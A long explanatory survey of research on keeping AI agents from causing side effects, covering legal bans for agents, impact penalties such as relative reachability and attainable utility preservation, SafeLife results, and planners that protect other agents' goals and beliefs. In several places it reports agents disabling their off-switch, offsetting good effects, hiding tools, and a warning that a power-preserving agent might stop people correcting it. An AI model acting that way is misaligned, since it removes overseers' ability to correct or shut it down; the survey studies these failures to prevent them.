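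Suppose these three laws are the only candidates, and each agent's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20. The margin then doubles every reported cost. The law with two bans scores 90 − 2 × 25 = 40, more than the 32 for no restrictions. The agent with a cost of 10 receives 14, the most it could have reported before the designer preferred no restrictions. The other agent's limit is 19, so it receives 19. Neither can raise its payment by exaggerating its cost, and an agent that reports more than its limit gets nothing. The designer pays 33 in total and keeps 57, which is 8 less than if it had known the costs from the start.

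The auction makes honesty each agent's best choice and ensures that no honest agent loses by taking part. Wu and colleagues prove that no other auction with these properties gives the designer a higher expected profit. Finding the winning law is NP-hard. Computing the payments requires more searches of the same kind, but not many, because for an agent with n bans the program only has to find the best law for each number of bans from 0 to n. The researchers support the method with proofs and small examples but give no timings on large systems.

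They describe their laws as self-enforcing because agents are willing to accept them. But in the model, once the designer chooses a law, agents can no longer take the actions it forbids. The model therefore doesn't cover an agent that takes the money and then writes to the storage anyway, so the designer may still need punishers or some other form of enforcement.

### Laws that always leave someone to blame

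Enforcement requires knowing whom to hold responsible. Under the gap-free laws of Shi and Naumov, at least one agent is responsible whenever the bad outcome occurs. An agent is *legally* responsible if it broke the law. When no agent broke the law, an agent is *counterfactually* responsible if it had a legal action that would have prevented the outcome whatever legal actions the others took.

In the river example, where the fish die if all three factories discharge waste on the same day, responsibility depends on the law and on the day:

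| Bans | Fish die on day 1 | Fish die on day 2 | Fish die on day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nobody | nobody | nobody |
| Factory 1 on day 1 | factory 1 (legally) | factories 2 and 3 | factories 2 and 3 |
| Factory 1 on day 1, factory 2 on day 2 | factory 1 (legally) | factory 2 (legally) | all three |
| Factory 1 on day 1, factory 2 on day 2, factory 3 on day 3 | factory 1 (legally) | factory 2 (legally) | factory 3 (legally) |

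Without a law, no factory can protect the fish alone, because the other two might choose whichever day it picks, so nobody is responsible under either definition. A single ban closes this gap by giving factories 2 and 3 a safe day.

With two bans, factories that obey the law can kill the fish only on day 3. Shi and Naumov hold factory 3 responsible if that happens, because it could have chosen day 1 or 2. By their definition, factories 1 and 2 are also responsible, since factory 1 could safely have used day 2, which is closed to factory 2, and factory 2 could have used day 1.

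With three bans, the fish can die only if somebody breaks the law. Any law that prevents the bad outcome in this way is therefore also gap-free.

A computer can check in polynomial time whether a law is gap-free, but finding a gap-free law with the fewest bans is NP-hard. Fast approximation methods can find one with at most m times the minimum number of bans, where m is the number of agents. If a widely used assumption called the Unique Games Conjecture is true, guaranteeing a factor below m − 1 is also NP-hard. For ten agents, a fast method can find a law with at most ten times the minimum number of bans, but probably no fast method can guarantee less than nine times the minimum.

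Shi and Naumov leave the agents' incentives out of their model, so a factory faces no penalty for being responsible. A punisher could use a gap-free law to identify whom to target, but under the law with one ban, the targets would often be two factories that had both obeyed it. A designer who wants to punish them must first decide whether failing to prevent harm deserves the same penalty as breaking the law.

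## Penalising an agent for changing what it could do later

Punishment, payment and blame all require someone to watch the agents and act when one of them breaks the law. An impact penalty needs nobody else, because the designer builds it into the agent's own objective. At each step, the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here r is the reward for the task, s′ is the baseline, d measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and λ sets how heavily that deviation is penalised. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) treats the baseline and the deviation measure as separate choices, since each can cause its own kind of bad behaviour.

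The penalty needs enough weight to deter unnecessary changes, but not so much that it prevents changes the task requires. Walking through a vase instead of around it saves an agent only a moment, so the penalty should outweigh the gain. But an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, and the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for breaking them.

The simplest penalty measures distance from the starting state. Amodei and colleagues objected that an agent with this penalty would resist every change, including those that other agents make. In the house with one screwdriver, the robot would be penalised if the tenant repaired the door handle. It could avoid the penalty by hiding the screwdriver, which is the kind of interference the penalty was meant to prevent.

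The result also depends on how the designer describes the world. A spinning fan changes constantly if the description includes the position of its blades, and not at all if it includes only whether the fan is on.

### Choosing the baseline

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the choice of baseline with a conveyor belt that moves one square after every action. In one version, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent only has to walk to a goal square, and the dish is not in its way. But once the person has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. If that state is the baseline, the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

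The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to take it.

This baseline fails when the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off the belt before the vase reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. After collecting its reward, the agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*.

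Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on its latest step only. The agent is penalised once for saving the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back.

Looking back only one step misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, doing nothing would no longer save it, so the broken vase is part of the baseline. Researchers therefore simulate the future twice, once with the agent's latest action and once without it, and assume in both cases that the agent does nothing afterwards.

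*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where even this is not enough. An agent opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over and break a vase. The simulation penalises the agent for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door later. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing means leaving the door open, so the broken vase becomes the default and the agent has no reason to prevent it. With the original inaction baseline, the agent closes the door, because the vase would have stayed intact if the agent had stayed at home.

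Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both offset effects of the agent's earlier actions, but only closing the door is desirable. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) note in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both, while the inaction baseline permits both. They suggest using a causal model of the environment so that the agent undoes what it did on the way to its goal but not the consequences of reaching it. This works only if the task has a distinct goal state.

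Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent driving on a winding road stops steering, the car crashes. If the penalty is measured against that crash, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

### Measuring lost options

A simple count of changes does not distinguish moving a box from wedging it permanently into a corner, so researchers have tried to measure what the agent can still do.

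One option is to penalise the agent according to how hard it is to return to the baseline. Any irreversible action then brings the maximum penalty, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. If the agent's task requires one irreversible action, it has no reason to avoid others.

*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, considers every state the agent might want to reach. If the agent needs at least n steps to get from x to y, the reachability ρ(x, y) is γⁿ, or zero if it cannot get there. When actions have uncertain results, ρ is the expected value of γⁿ under the best policy. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline, over all states in the set S:

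$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\rho(s'_t, s) - \rho(s_t, s),\, 0\big)$$

Suppose the screwdriver can be on the bench, in the robot's gripper, on top of a tall cupboard or broken. The robot needs one step to move it between the bench and the gripper, one to move it between the gripper and the cupboard, and one to break it while holding it. Nobody can repair it. With γ = 0.9, the reachability of each position is as follows:

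| Screwdriver is now | Bench | Gripper | Cupboard | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the bench | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| In the gripper | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| On the cupboard | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Broken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the baseline is the screwdriver on the bench, the penalty for breaking it is (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0)/4 = 0.6775. If the robot keeps the screwdriver in its gripper, only the state with the screwdriver on the bench becomes harder to reach, so the penalty is 0.1/4 = 0.025. If it puts the screwdriver on the cupboard, the penalty is 0.19/4 = 0.0475.

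### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues later derived a similar measure from a simpler idea. Side effects matter because someone may want the agent to do another task in the same place, and a broken vase cannot hold flowers. They therefore give the agent an extra reward for being able to complete possible future tasks. If task i has probability F(i) and the agent needs nᵢ steps to complete it, the basic reward at the end of the current task is

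$$\lambda \sum_i F(i)\,\gamma^{n_i}$$

This version encourages interference. If a person eats the sushi, the agent can no longer do any task that involves sushi, so it takes the dish away. In the screwdriver example, the robot would earn the most by keeping the screwdriver in its gripper, where every other position is one step away.

To prevent this, the researchers compare the agent with an imaginary one that starts from the inaction baseline and needs n′ᵢ steps. The agent receives credit for a task only when both have finished it:

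$$\lambda \sum_i F(i)\,\min\big(\gamma^{n_i}, \gamma^{n'_i}\big)$$

With four equally likely tasks, one for each position of the screwdriver, and λ = 1, the results are:

| Screwdriver ends up | Relative reachability penalty | Future-tasks reward, basic | Future-tasks reward, with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the bench | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| In the gripper | 0.025 | 0.925 | 0.855 |
| On the cupboard | 0.0475 | 0.88 | 0.8325 |
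| Broken | 0.6775 | 0.25 | 0.2025 |

In every row, the penalty and the reward with the baseline add up to 0.88, so the two methods give the robot the same incentives. The researchers proved that this holds whenever the results of actions are certain. They also proved that in such environments, an agent with no task of its own can never earn more of the corrected reward by departing from the default policy. They left environments with uncertain results to later work.

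### Preserving the ability to pursue random goals

*Attainable utility preservation*, the method in *Conservative Agency*, replaces individual states with *auxiliary reward functions*. Each function assigns rewards to states and represents a goal the agent might have had. These goals need not relate to the task, and Turner and colleagues generated the functions at random.

For each auxiliary function i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could earn if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅:

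$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The denominator keeps the penalty comparable when the auxiliary rewards are larger or smaller.

Suppose there is only one auxiliary function. At each step it pays 0.8 if the screwdriver is on the bench, 0.2 if it is in the gripper, 0.5 if it is on the cupboard and 0.1 if it is broken. The robot is holding the screwdriver and γ is 0.9. If the robot breaks it, it earns 0.2 now and 0.1 at every later step, a total of 1.1. The other actions work out as follows:

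| Action | Q | Change compared with doing nothing | Change divided by 6.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Return it to the bench | 7.40 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Put it on the cupboard | 6.64 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Break it | 1.10 | 5.76 | 0.84 |

With λ = 0.67, the value used in most of Turner and colleagues' experiments, the penalty for breaking the screwdriver is 0.56, more than half the reward of 1 for finishing a task.

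Even a random goal can protect the screwdriver, because reversible actions barely change how much discounted reward the agent could get from any goal. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, that total is at most 10. A change that the agent can undo in one step alters it by at most 1, whereas breaking something can remove almost all of it.

The penalty also applies when the robot returns the screwdriver, although this improves its position. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses to discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that does so can achieve more than one that is switched off, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also discourages desirable changes.

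None of these measures distinguishes harmful effects from harmless ones. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that releases a little poison over one that releases a larger amount of oxygen. A designer can choose auxiliary functions that distinguish between the two, but must then specify what people value, which the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

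### Results in small grid worlds

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and measures, scoring the best behaviour 1 and the unwanted behaviour 0. On the sushi belt, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. An agent penalised using relative reachability or attainable utility, measured from the starting state, scored 0 because it took the dish. With either inaction baseline instead, the agent scored close to 1.

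In another test, the agent had to push a box out of its way. Without a penalty, it took the shortest route, wedged the box into a corner and scored 0. Penalising only the difficulty of returning to the baseline did not help, because a push in either direction made the starting state unreachable. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored close to 1.

The researchers tuned the weight for each environment using this score, which counted the side effects. Tuning the weight this way requires a designer to list the side effects in advance.

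Turner and colleagues used five tests in 2019. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. They removed one design choice at a time:

| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
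| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Same, but starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Same, but inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Same, but penalising losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The agents in the last five rows had a perfect model of the environment. A version of attainable utility preservation that learned without such a model failed the off-switch test because it compared only the next step. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains. The choice of baseline may therefore matter more than whether the penalty uses states or random goals.

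The 2020 tests of the future-tasks reward included a puzzle in which agents collected coins and could get boxes permanently stuck. With two boxes, an agent with no extra reward caused two side effects per episode, and one with the exact future-tasks reward caused none. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, but an agent using a neural-network approximation caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with three for the agent with no extra reward.

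Memory is a problem for relative reachability too, because it compares every pair of states. Even a single robot on the 100-by-100 warehouse floor has 100 million such pairs.

### A larger test: SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley introduced a harder benchmark in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). They wrote that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli set out to use attainable utility preservation in such environments in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020).

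SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Small disturbances can spread unpredictably. An agent moves through the grid and earns rewards for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. Its rewards don't depend on the green cells, which form fragile patterns. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end differ from what they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4 points.

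The grids have billions of possible states, so Turner and colleagues could not assign a random reward to each. Instead, they trained the agent in stages:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each view of the grid into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward.
2. For a million steps, a second network learned how much of this reward the agent could obtain from different situations.
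3. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent learned its real task with the penalty, whose weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

The researchers compared it with an agent that used the same learning method without a penalty. They usually averaged results over four sets of eight grids, with five training runs on most sets.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward |
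|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Create grey cells, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

The penalty reduced side effects in all four tasks and lowered the reward in only one. Turner and colleagues suspected that it also helped the agent learn, which would explain the higher rewards.

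An agent penalised for every cell that differed from its starting state caused fewer side effects than an agent using attainable utility preservation in two of the three tasks without random cells, but it earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, it wandered and usually earned nothing.

Some results remain unexplained. In the earlier grid worlds, more auxiliary functions had led to fewer side effects, but in SafeLife, one auxiliary function worked better than four or eight. The main comparison tested agents on the same grids they had trained on. When the researchers trained agents on more grids, side effects tended to increase, although they stayed below those of the unpenalised agent.

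Lindner and colleagues expect impact penalties to cause trouble in chaotic environments, where even a normal movement can change almost everything that follows, so any action brings a large penalty. If the designer lowers the penalty's weight so that the agent can move, the penalty may become too small to prevent real damage. They suggest comparing the probabilities of different outcomes with and without the agent, instead of comparing two exact futures.

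### Choosing the weight

In the 2019 grid worlds, a penalty weight λ above 1 always stopped the agent from finishing its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The change was then as large as the denominator, which made the penalty equal to λ. The agent therefore received 1 − λ for success, which is negative if λ is above 1. In SafeLife, a weight of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

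Designers often start with a high penalty weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of good weights can be very narrow, so a single reduction may take the agent from doing nothing to doing damage. In an extreme case described in *RLVP* (2026), agents trained on a penalty with no reward for the task failed at the task in every training run.

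A newer approach adjusts the weight while the agent works. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) tested this in text-based games, raising the weight of a similar penalty after a language-model agent committed an avoidable ethical violation and lowering it otherwise. In one game, a target violation rate of 15% reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. A target of 5% reduced them to 6.2%, but average reward fell from 54 to 39.5. This method needs someone to recognise violations after they happen, and it controls their long-run rate, so it is poorly suited to rare disasters.

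Other work has changed what the agent tries to preserve. The robot planner in *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) estimates how much effort a plan will add to likely future tasks. In one example, a robot clearing space for a block uses this estimate to put another block somewhere harmless, with slightly more effort at first, instead of in a region it will need for its next task. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative effects, and combines this with a model of what other agents want.

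### An agent that will learn its real objective later

The early papers justified their penalties mainly with examples. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) asked what problem such a penalty solves. In their model, a designer knows the true objective but reveals it to the agent only after a delay. Until then, the agent knows only how likely each objective is. Similarly, a restaurant has to prepare for many possible orders before the first customer arrives.

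The researchers proved that the best policy balances the reward the agent expects before it learns the objective against its ability to pursue whatever objective it is given. If the designer reveals the objective with probability p at each step, the agent should act as if its reward in state s were

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}[V_R^*(s)]$$

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. The averages 𝔼 cover all possible objectives R, and V*_R(s) is the most the agent could earn from s if it knew that R was the true one.

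Suppose the designer wants the screwdriver in one of its four positions, each equally likely to be the one wanted, and gives a reward of 1 for every step it is there. The agent's expected reward per step is 0.25 wherever the screwdriver is. But with γ = 0.9, an agent that knew the objective could get a discounted total reward of 8.8 on average if the screwdriver were on the bench, and only 2.5 if it were broken. If the agent expects to learn the objective after about ten steps, p is 0.1. R′ is then about 1.11 for the screwdriver on the bench and 0.48 for the broken one, so the agent should avoid breaking it.

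The model also relates the penalty's weight to how soon the agent expects to learn its objective. When the researchers rewrote the solution as a penalty for losing value compared with a baseline, the weight was p/(1 − p), which is about 0.11 if p is 0.1 and 1 if p is 0.5. The sooner an agent expects to learn its objective, the more careful it should be to preserve its options.

Turner and colleagues tested the idea by revealing a new objective to agents after ten steps in two of the earlier grid worlds. In the world with the crate, the agent trained with attainable utility preservation did better than an unpenalised agent on 780 of 1,000 random objectives. In the world with the person, it did better on only 493, and the researchers did not know why the results differed. The proof supports preserving options in general, but it does not show that attainable utility preservation is the best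 way to do so. The researchers did not derive that method from their model, and they wrote that choosing a baseline "remains more of an art than a science".

Their model assumes that the designer manages to reveal the objective whatever the agent does. They warn that in an environment shared with people, an agent that seeks to preserve its own power might prevent those people from correcting it.

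### Whose abilities the penalty protects

An agent that expects a new objective has reason to protect its ability to pursue that objective. All three measures track what the agent itself could do later. Penalising changes to the agent's options also protects other people when they would lose the same options. Nobody can use a broken screwdriver, so a robot that keeps one intact for its own later use also protects the tenant.

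The robot and the tenant may have different abilities, though. When the robot leaves the screwdriver on top of the tall cupboard, its relative reachability penalty is only 0.0475, because it can bring the screwdriver back in two steps. If the designer sets γ to 1, which ignores the time this takes, the penalty is zero. But a tenant who cannot reach the top of the cupboard has lost the screwdriver. With the random goal from the earlier calculation, the robot is even penalised less for putting the screwdriver on the cupboard than for returning it to the bench.

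The penalties do little about the original problem either, since the robot is penalised just 0.025 for keeping the screwdriver in its gripper. Turner and colleagues say in the SafeLife paper that they "neither assume nor model the presence of another agent". To penalise the robot for the tenant's loss, a designer has to measure what the tenant can still do.

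## Counting the damage to other agents' goals

Planning researchers worried about harm to others long before the work on impact penalties. A 1994 proposal lets a designer give a planner two kinds of constraint. A "dont-disturb" constraint forbids the agent to make a condition false, even if the agent then has to give up its goal. A "restore" constraint lets the agent make the condition false temporarily but requires it to restore the condition afterwards, unless doing so would prevent it from achieving its goal. In the house with one screwdriver, the designer could ask the robot to restore "screwdriver on bench", and the robot would return the screwdriver after putting up the shelf. The planner can detect threats to these conditions in polynomial time, but it protects only the conditions the designer specified.

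In Klassen and colleagues' approach, the designer instead lists goals that other agents might have, and the planner works out which changes would interfere with those goals.

### Changed facts, blocked goals and broken plans

They define three kinds of side effect:

- A *changed fact* is one that the robot's plan makes true or false although its goal did not ask for this.
- A *goal side effect* is a goal that another agent could have reached before the robot's plan and cannot reach afterwards.
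- A *plan side effect* occurs when a particular plan would have taken another agent to its goal before but no longer does. The researchers call this a policy side effect.

Suppose the tenant plans to take the screwdriver from the bench, and can reach into a drawer but not to the top of the tall cupboard. After putting up the shelf, the robot has four places to leave the screwdriver:

| Screwdriver ends up | Changed facts | Tenant's goal blocked? | Tenant's plan broken? |
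|---|---|---|---|
| On the bench | 0 | no | no |
| In the drawer | 2 | no | yes |
| On the cupboard | 2 | yes | yes |
| In the gripper | 2 | yes | yes |

Putting the screwdriver in the drawer changes as many facts as putting it in the cupboard, because either way it moves from one place to another. Only the tenant's abilities, not the robot's, distinguish the two cases. The tenant can still do the job by changing plans if the screwdriver is in the drawer, but can't do it if the screwdriver is in the cupboard.

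To compare plans, the designer makes a list H of goals, each paired with the agent that might have it, and gives each pair a weight w. The score of the robot's plan is the total weight of the goals it blocks:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{(G,i)\,\in\,H} w(G,i)\cdot \begin{cases}1 & \text{if agent } i \text{ can no longer reach } G\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The weight w(G, i) can be the probability that agent i acts next and wants G. The plan with the lowest score is then the most likely to leave the next agent's goal reachable. A designer who cares about freedom of choice can also give weight to goals that nobody is likely to pursue.

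### A truck that leaks oil

In the researchers' main example, a robot truck crosses a grid to reach a factory and leaks oil on every cell it touches. Animals can't enter oily cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, the oil cuts the animals off from all three.

The truck can clean up to three cells. If it cleans the right ones as it goes, the beaver can reach the tree and the raccoon can reach the fountain by a detour, so only the wood stays out of reach and one goal is blocked instead of three. But if the animals had already settled on their routes, two of the three routes would fail: the beaver's route to the wood and the raccoon's original route to the fountain.

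When the researchers set the planner to minimise broken plans instead, it found a route for the truck that broke only one plan. Blocking a goal also breaks the plan that led to it, so this route can block at most one goal. It therefore blocks no more goals than the first cleaning route and breaks fewer plans.

### How the planner finds the least harmful plan

The method turns the search into an ordinary planning problem in which some actions cost points. Once the robot has reached its own goal, the planner must go through the list and either tick or cross off every goal. A tick is free, but the planner may use it only after finding a way for the other agent to reach that goal. A cross is always available and costs the goal's weight. In the house, the cheapest plan looks like this:

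1. The robot takes the screwdriver, puts up the shelf and returns the screwdriver to the bench.
2. The planner saves a copy of the resulting state.
3. Acting as the tenant, it takes the screwdriver and fixes the door handle.
4. It ticks off the tenant's goal at no cost.

The planner goes back to the saved copy before trying each further goal on the list. If the robot had kept the screwdriver, the planner would have incurred the penalty for a cross. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues prove in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* that the optimal solution always begins with a robot plan that has the lowest possible score.

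Checking a known plan takes less work because the planner can reason backwards from the goal. To fix the handle, the tenant must hold the screwdriver, and to take it, the tenant must find it on the bench. The planner therefore only has to check whether the handle is already fixed, the tenant already has the screwdriver, or the screwdriver is on the bench, since the tenant's plan still works if any of these is true.

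This scheme doesn't penalize the robot for taking extra actions, so the robot would accept a detour of any length to save a single goal. Klassen and colleagues leave the trade-off between extra actions and saved goals to later work.

### Fewer side effects, at least ten times the computing time

The researchers tested the wildlife problem and nine others adapted from planning competitions. In these, planes carry passengers, hoists store crates, or robots paint floor tiles that no robot can stand on afterwards. Added up over the ten problems, the results were:

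| What the planner minimised | Changed facts | Broken plans, out of 52 | Blocked goals, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary planning) | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Changed facts | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Broken plans | not reported | 11 | not reported |
| Blocked goals | not reported | not reported | 1 |

Minimising the number of changed facts cut that number by about a third but reduced the damage to the other agents' plans much less. In one tile problem, it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable.

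The reduction in blocked goals rests on little evidence, because ordinary planning blocked a goal in only three of the ten problems. Klassen and colleagues say it is hard to draw conclusions because so much depends on the details of each environment.

Ordinary planning took at most half a second. The other methods each took about 6 to 100 seconds, including translation time. Minimising blocked goals took the longest because the planner has to solve every goal on the list as well as its own.

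Irrelevant objects made minimising blocked goals even slower. When the researchers tripled the number of objects in one of the crate problems, the time it took rose from 17 seconds to 102, while ordinary planning still took 0.4 seconds. This is partly because the simple implementation writes out every possible action before it starts.

*Planning with Minimal Disruption* (2025) uses a similar translation but goes back to penalising changed facts. This doesn't require a list of other agents' goals, but it has the weakness described above.

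### Rewarding an agent for what others can still achieve

A blocked goal is all or nothing, while a screwdriver in an awkward place only makes the tenant's job longer. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues handle such cases with reinforcement learning. While the agent works, it receives its usual reward r₁, multiplied by a weight α₁. When it finishes, in state s′, it also receives a term F for the rewards others can expect from then on:

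$$\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2\, F(s')$$

The researchers call α₁ and α₂ *caring coefficients*. The agent ignores everyone else if α₂ is zero, and ignores its own costs if α₁ is zero.

The agent may not know what the others want, so the designer supplies several possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). A value function says how much reward another agent can expect from each state. The researchers propose three ways of combining them, where s₀ is the state before the agent acted:

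| Version | F(s′) |
|---|---|
| Average | $\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$ |
| Worst case | $\min_V V(s')$ |
| Loss-only | $\sum_V P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),V(s_0)\big)$ |

The average and worst-case versions reward the agent for making others better off, while the loss-only version discourages harm without rewarding improvements.

Suppose an upstairs tenant and a downstairs tenant are equally likely to need the screwdriver next. Each loses one point for every step the job takes, or 50 points if the job is impossible.

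| Screwdriver ends up | Upstairs tenant | Downstairs tenant | Average | Worst case | Loss-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the bench, where it was | −6 | −4 | −5 | −6 | −5 |
| On the hall table | −7 | −1 | **−4** | −7 | −5.5 |
| On the stairs | −5 | −5 | −5 | **−5** | −5.5 |
| In the gripper | −50 | −50 | −50 | −50 | −50 |

If the first three places are equally convenient for the robot, the average version sends it to the hall table, the worst-case version to the stairs and the loss-only version back to the bench. In all three versions, even a small weight α₂ makes the robot let go of the screwdriver. For example, if the robot loses two points by returning to the bench and saves the tenants 45 on average, then with α₁ = 1 and no discounting it goes back whenever α₂ is above 2/45, or about 0.04.

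The same pattern appeared in a test where six agents took turns playing with a doll. With the average version, the first agent left the doll near most of the others. With the worst-case version, it chose the best spot for the agent farthest away. With the loss-only version, it put the doll back, since any move would have hurt one of the others. An agent that considered only its own future use left the doll by its own door, and one with no extra term took the doll with it when it left.

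### Tests in a shared kitchen

In four kitchen tests, the researchers compared this method with an agent that considered only its own future tasks. The numbers show how many extra steps the first agent took and how many extra steps this caused the next agent:

| Method | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra term | 0, next agent fails | 0, next agent fails | 0, next agent fails | 0, 0 |
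| Considers its own future tasks | 1, 0 | 1, next agent fails | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Considers the next agent | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad test, the food spoils unless somebody closes the fridge. Both agents have the same abilities, so an agent that thinks only about itself does just as well. In the peanut test, the next cook has a peanut allergy. An agent without the allergy only wipes the kitchen down, which takes one step, when it should disinfect it, which takes two. In the salt test, a tall agent puts the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter agent needs an extra step to get it. In the cookie test, the first agent turns on an oven it doesn't need, which saves the next agent two steps.

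In the tests, the agent knew exactly what the next cook would need, which is a strong assumption. The results show that the reward produces considerate behaviour if the designer has the right information, but they don't show how the designer would get it.

Too much weight on others can also make the overall result worse. In the factory with one key, a small weight was enough to make the first agent drop the key off on its way out. With a larger weight, the agent carried materials to the factory for the second agent. This reduced its own reward a lot and helped the second agent only a little, so the average reward of the two fell.

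A variant of the reward counts which tasks others can still start, much like the count of blocked goals. An agent fetches a package from a locked mail room and then has to leave the key in one of three places. Five others may need the key next, each with equal probability, but not all of them can enter every room:

| Weight α₂ | Where the agent leaves the key | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nearest room | 2 of 5 |
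| 5 | second room | 4 of 5 |
| 25 | distant common area | all 5 |

The weight determines how many extra steps the agent will take to give other agents access. At a weight of 5, giving two more of the five agents access is worth 5 × 0.4 = 2 points, so the agent will walk about two extra steps to do it.

The agent receives the extra term only when it finishes, so an agent that has done damage may get more reward by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proved that this can't happen with the average version if every step gives the agent a negative reward, later rewards count in full and the agent has some way to finish.

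### Side effects on what people know

A tenant who can open the drawer may still never find the screwdriver, because nobody told them it was there. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) point out that a robot can change the physical world and also what people know or believe. For instance, it can give someone a false belief by moving an object they think they can find, or leave them ignorant by changing a password. Even a true belief can do harm. If a virtual assistant tells someone that the mall is open during a pandemic, they may go there and get infected.

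To account for this, the researchers replaced the value function V(s) in the robot's extra reward with V(h, s), where s is the state and h is the history of what a person has seen. People act on what they have seen, so what they can expect depends on h as well as s.

They tested this in a kitchen where cooking utensils are in one cupboard and dishes in another. The robot needs both to cook. The person who comes in afterwards can't see into closed cupboards and did not watch the robot. The table shows how many points the robot's choice cost the person:

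| Situation | Robot considers what the person has seen | Robot has no extra term | Robot assumes the person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person wants dishes, will check both cupboards | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Person wants utensils, will check both cupboards | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Person wants dishes, will check only one cupboard | 0 | person fails | 0 |
| Floor is wet, with a warning sign | 0 | 10 | 10 |
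| Cupboard contains expired food | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The robot with no extra term put everything in whichever cupboard was quicker for it. The robot that assumed the person could see everything put everything in the cupboard that was quicker for the person, who then looked in the wrong place for the utensils. Only the robot that took the person's view into account returned each item to where the person expected it. It also walked around the warning sign instead of knocking it over, and closed the cupboard with the expired food so the person would not eat any.

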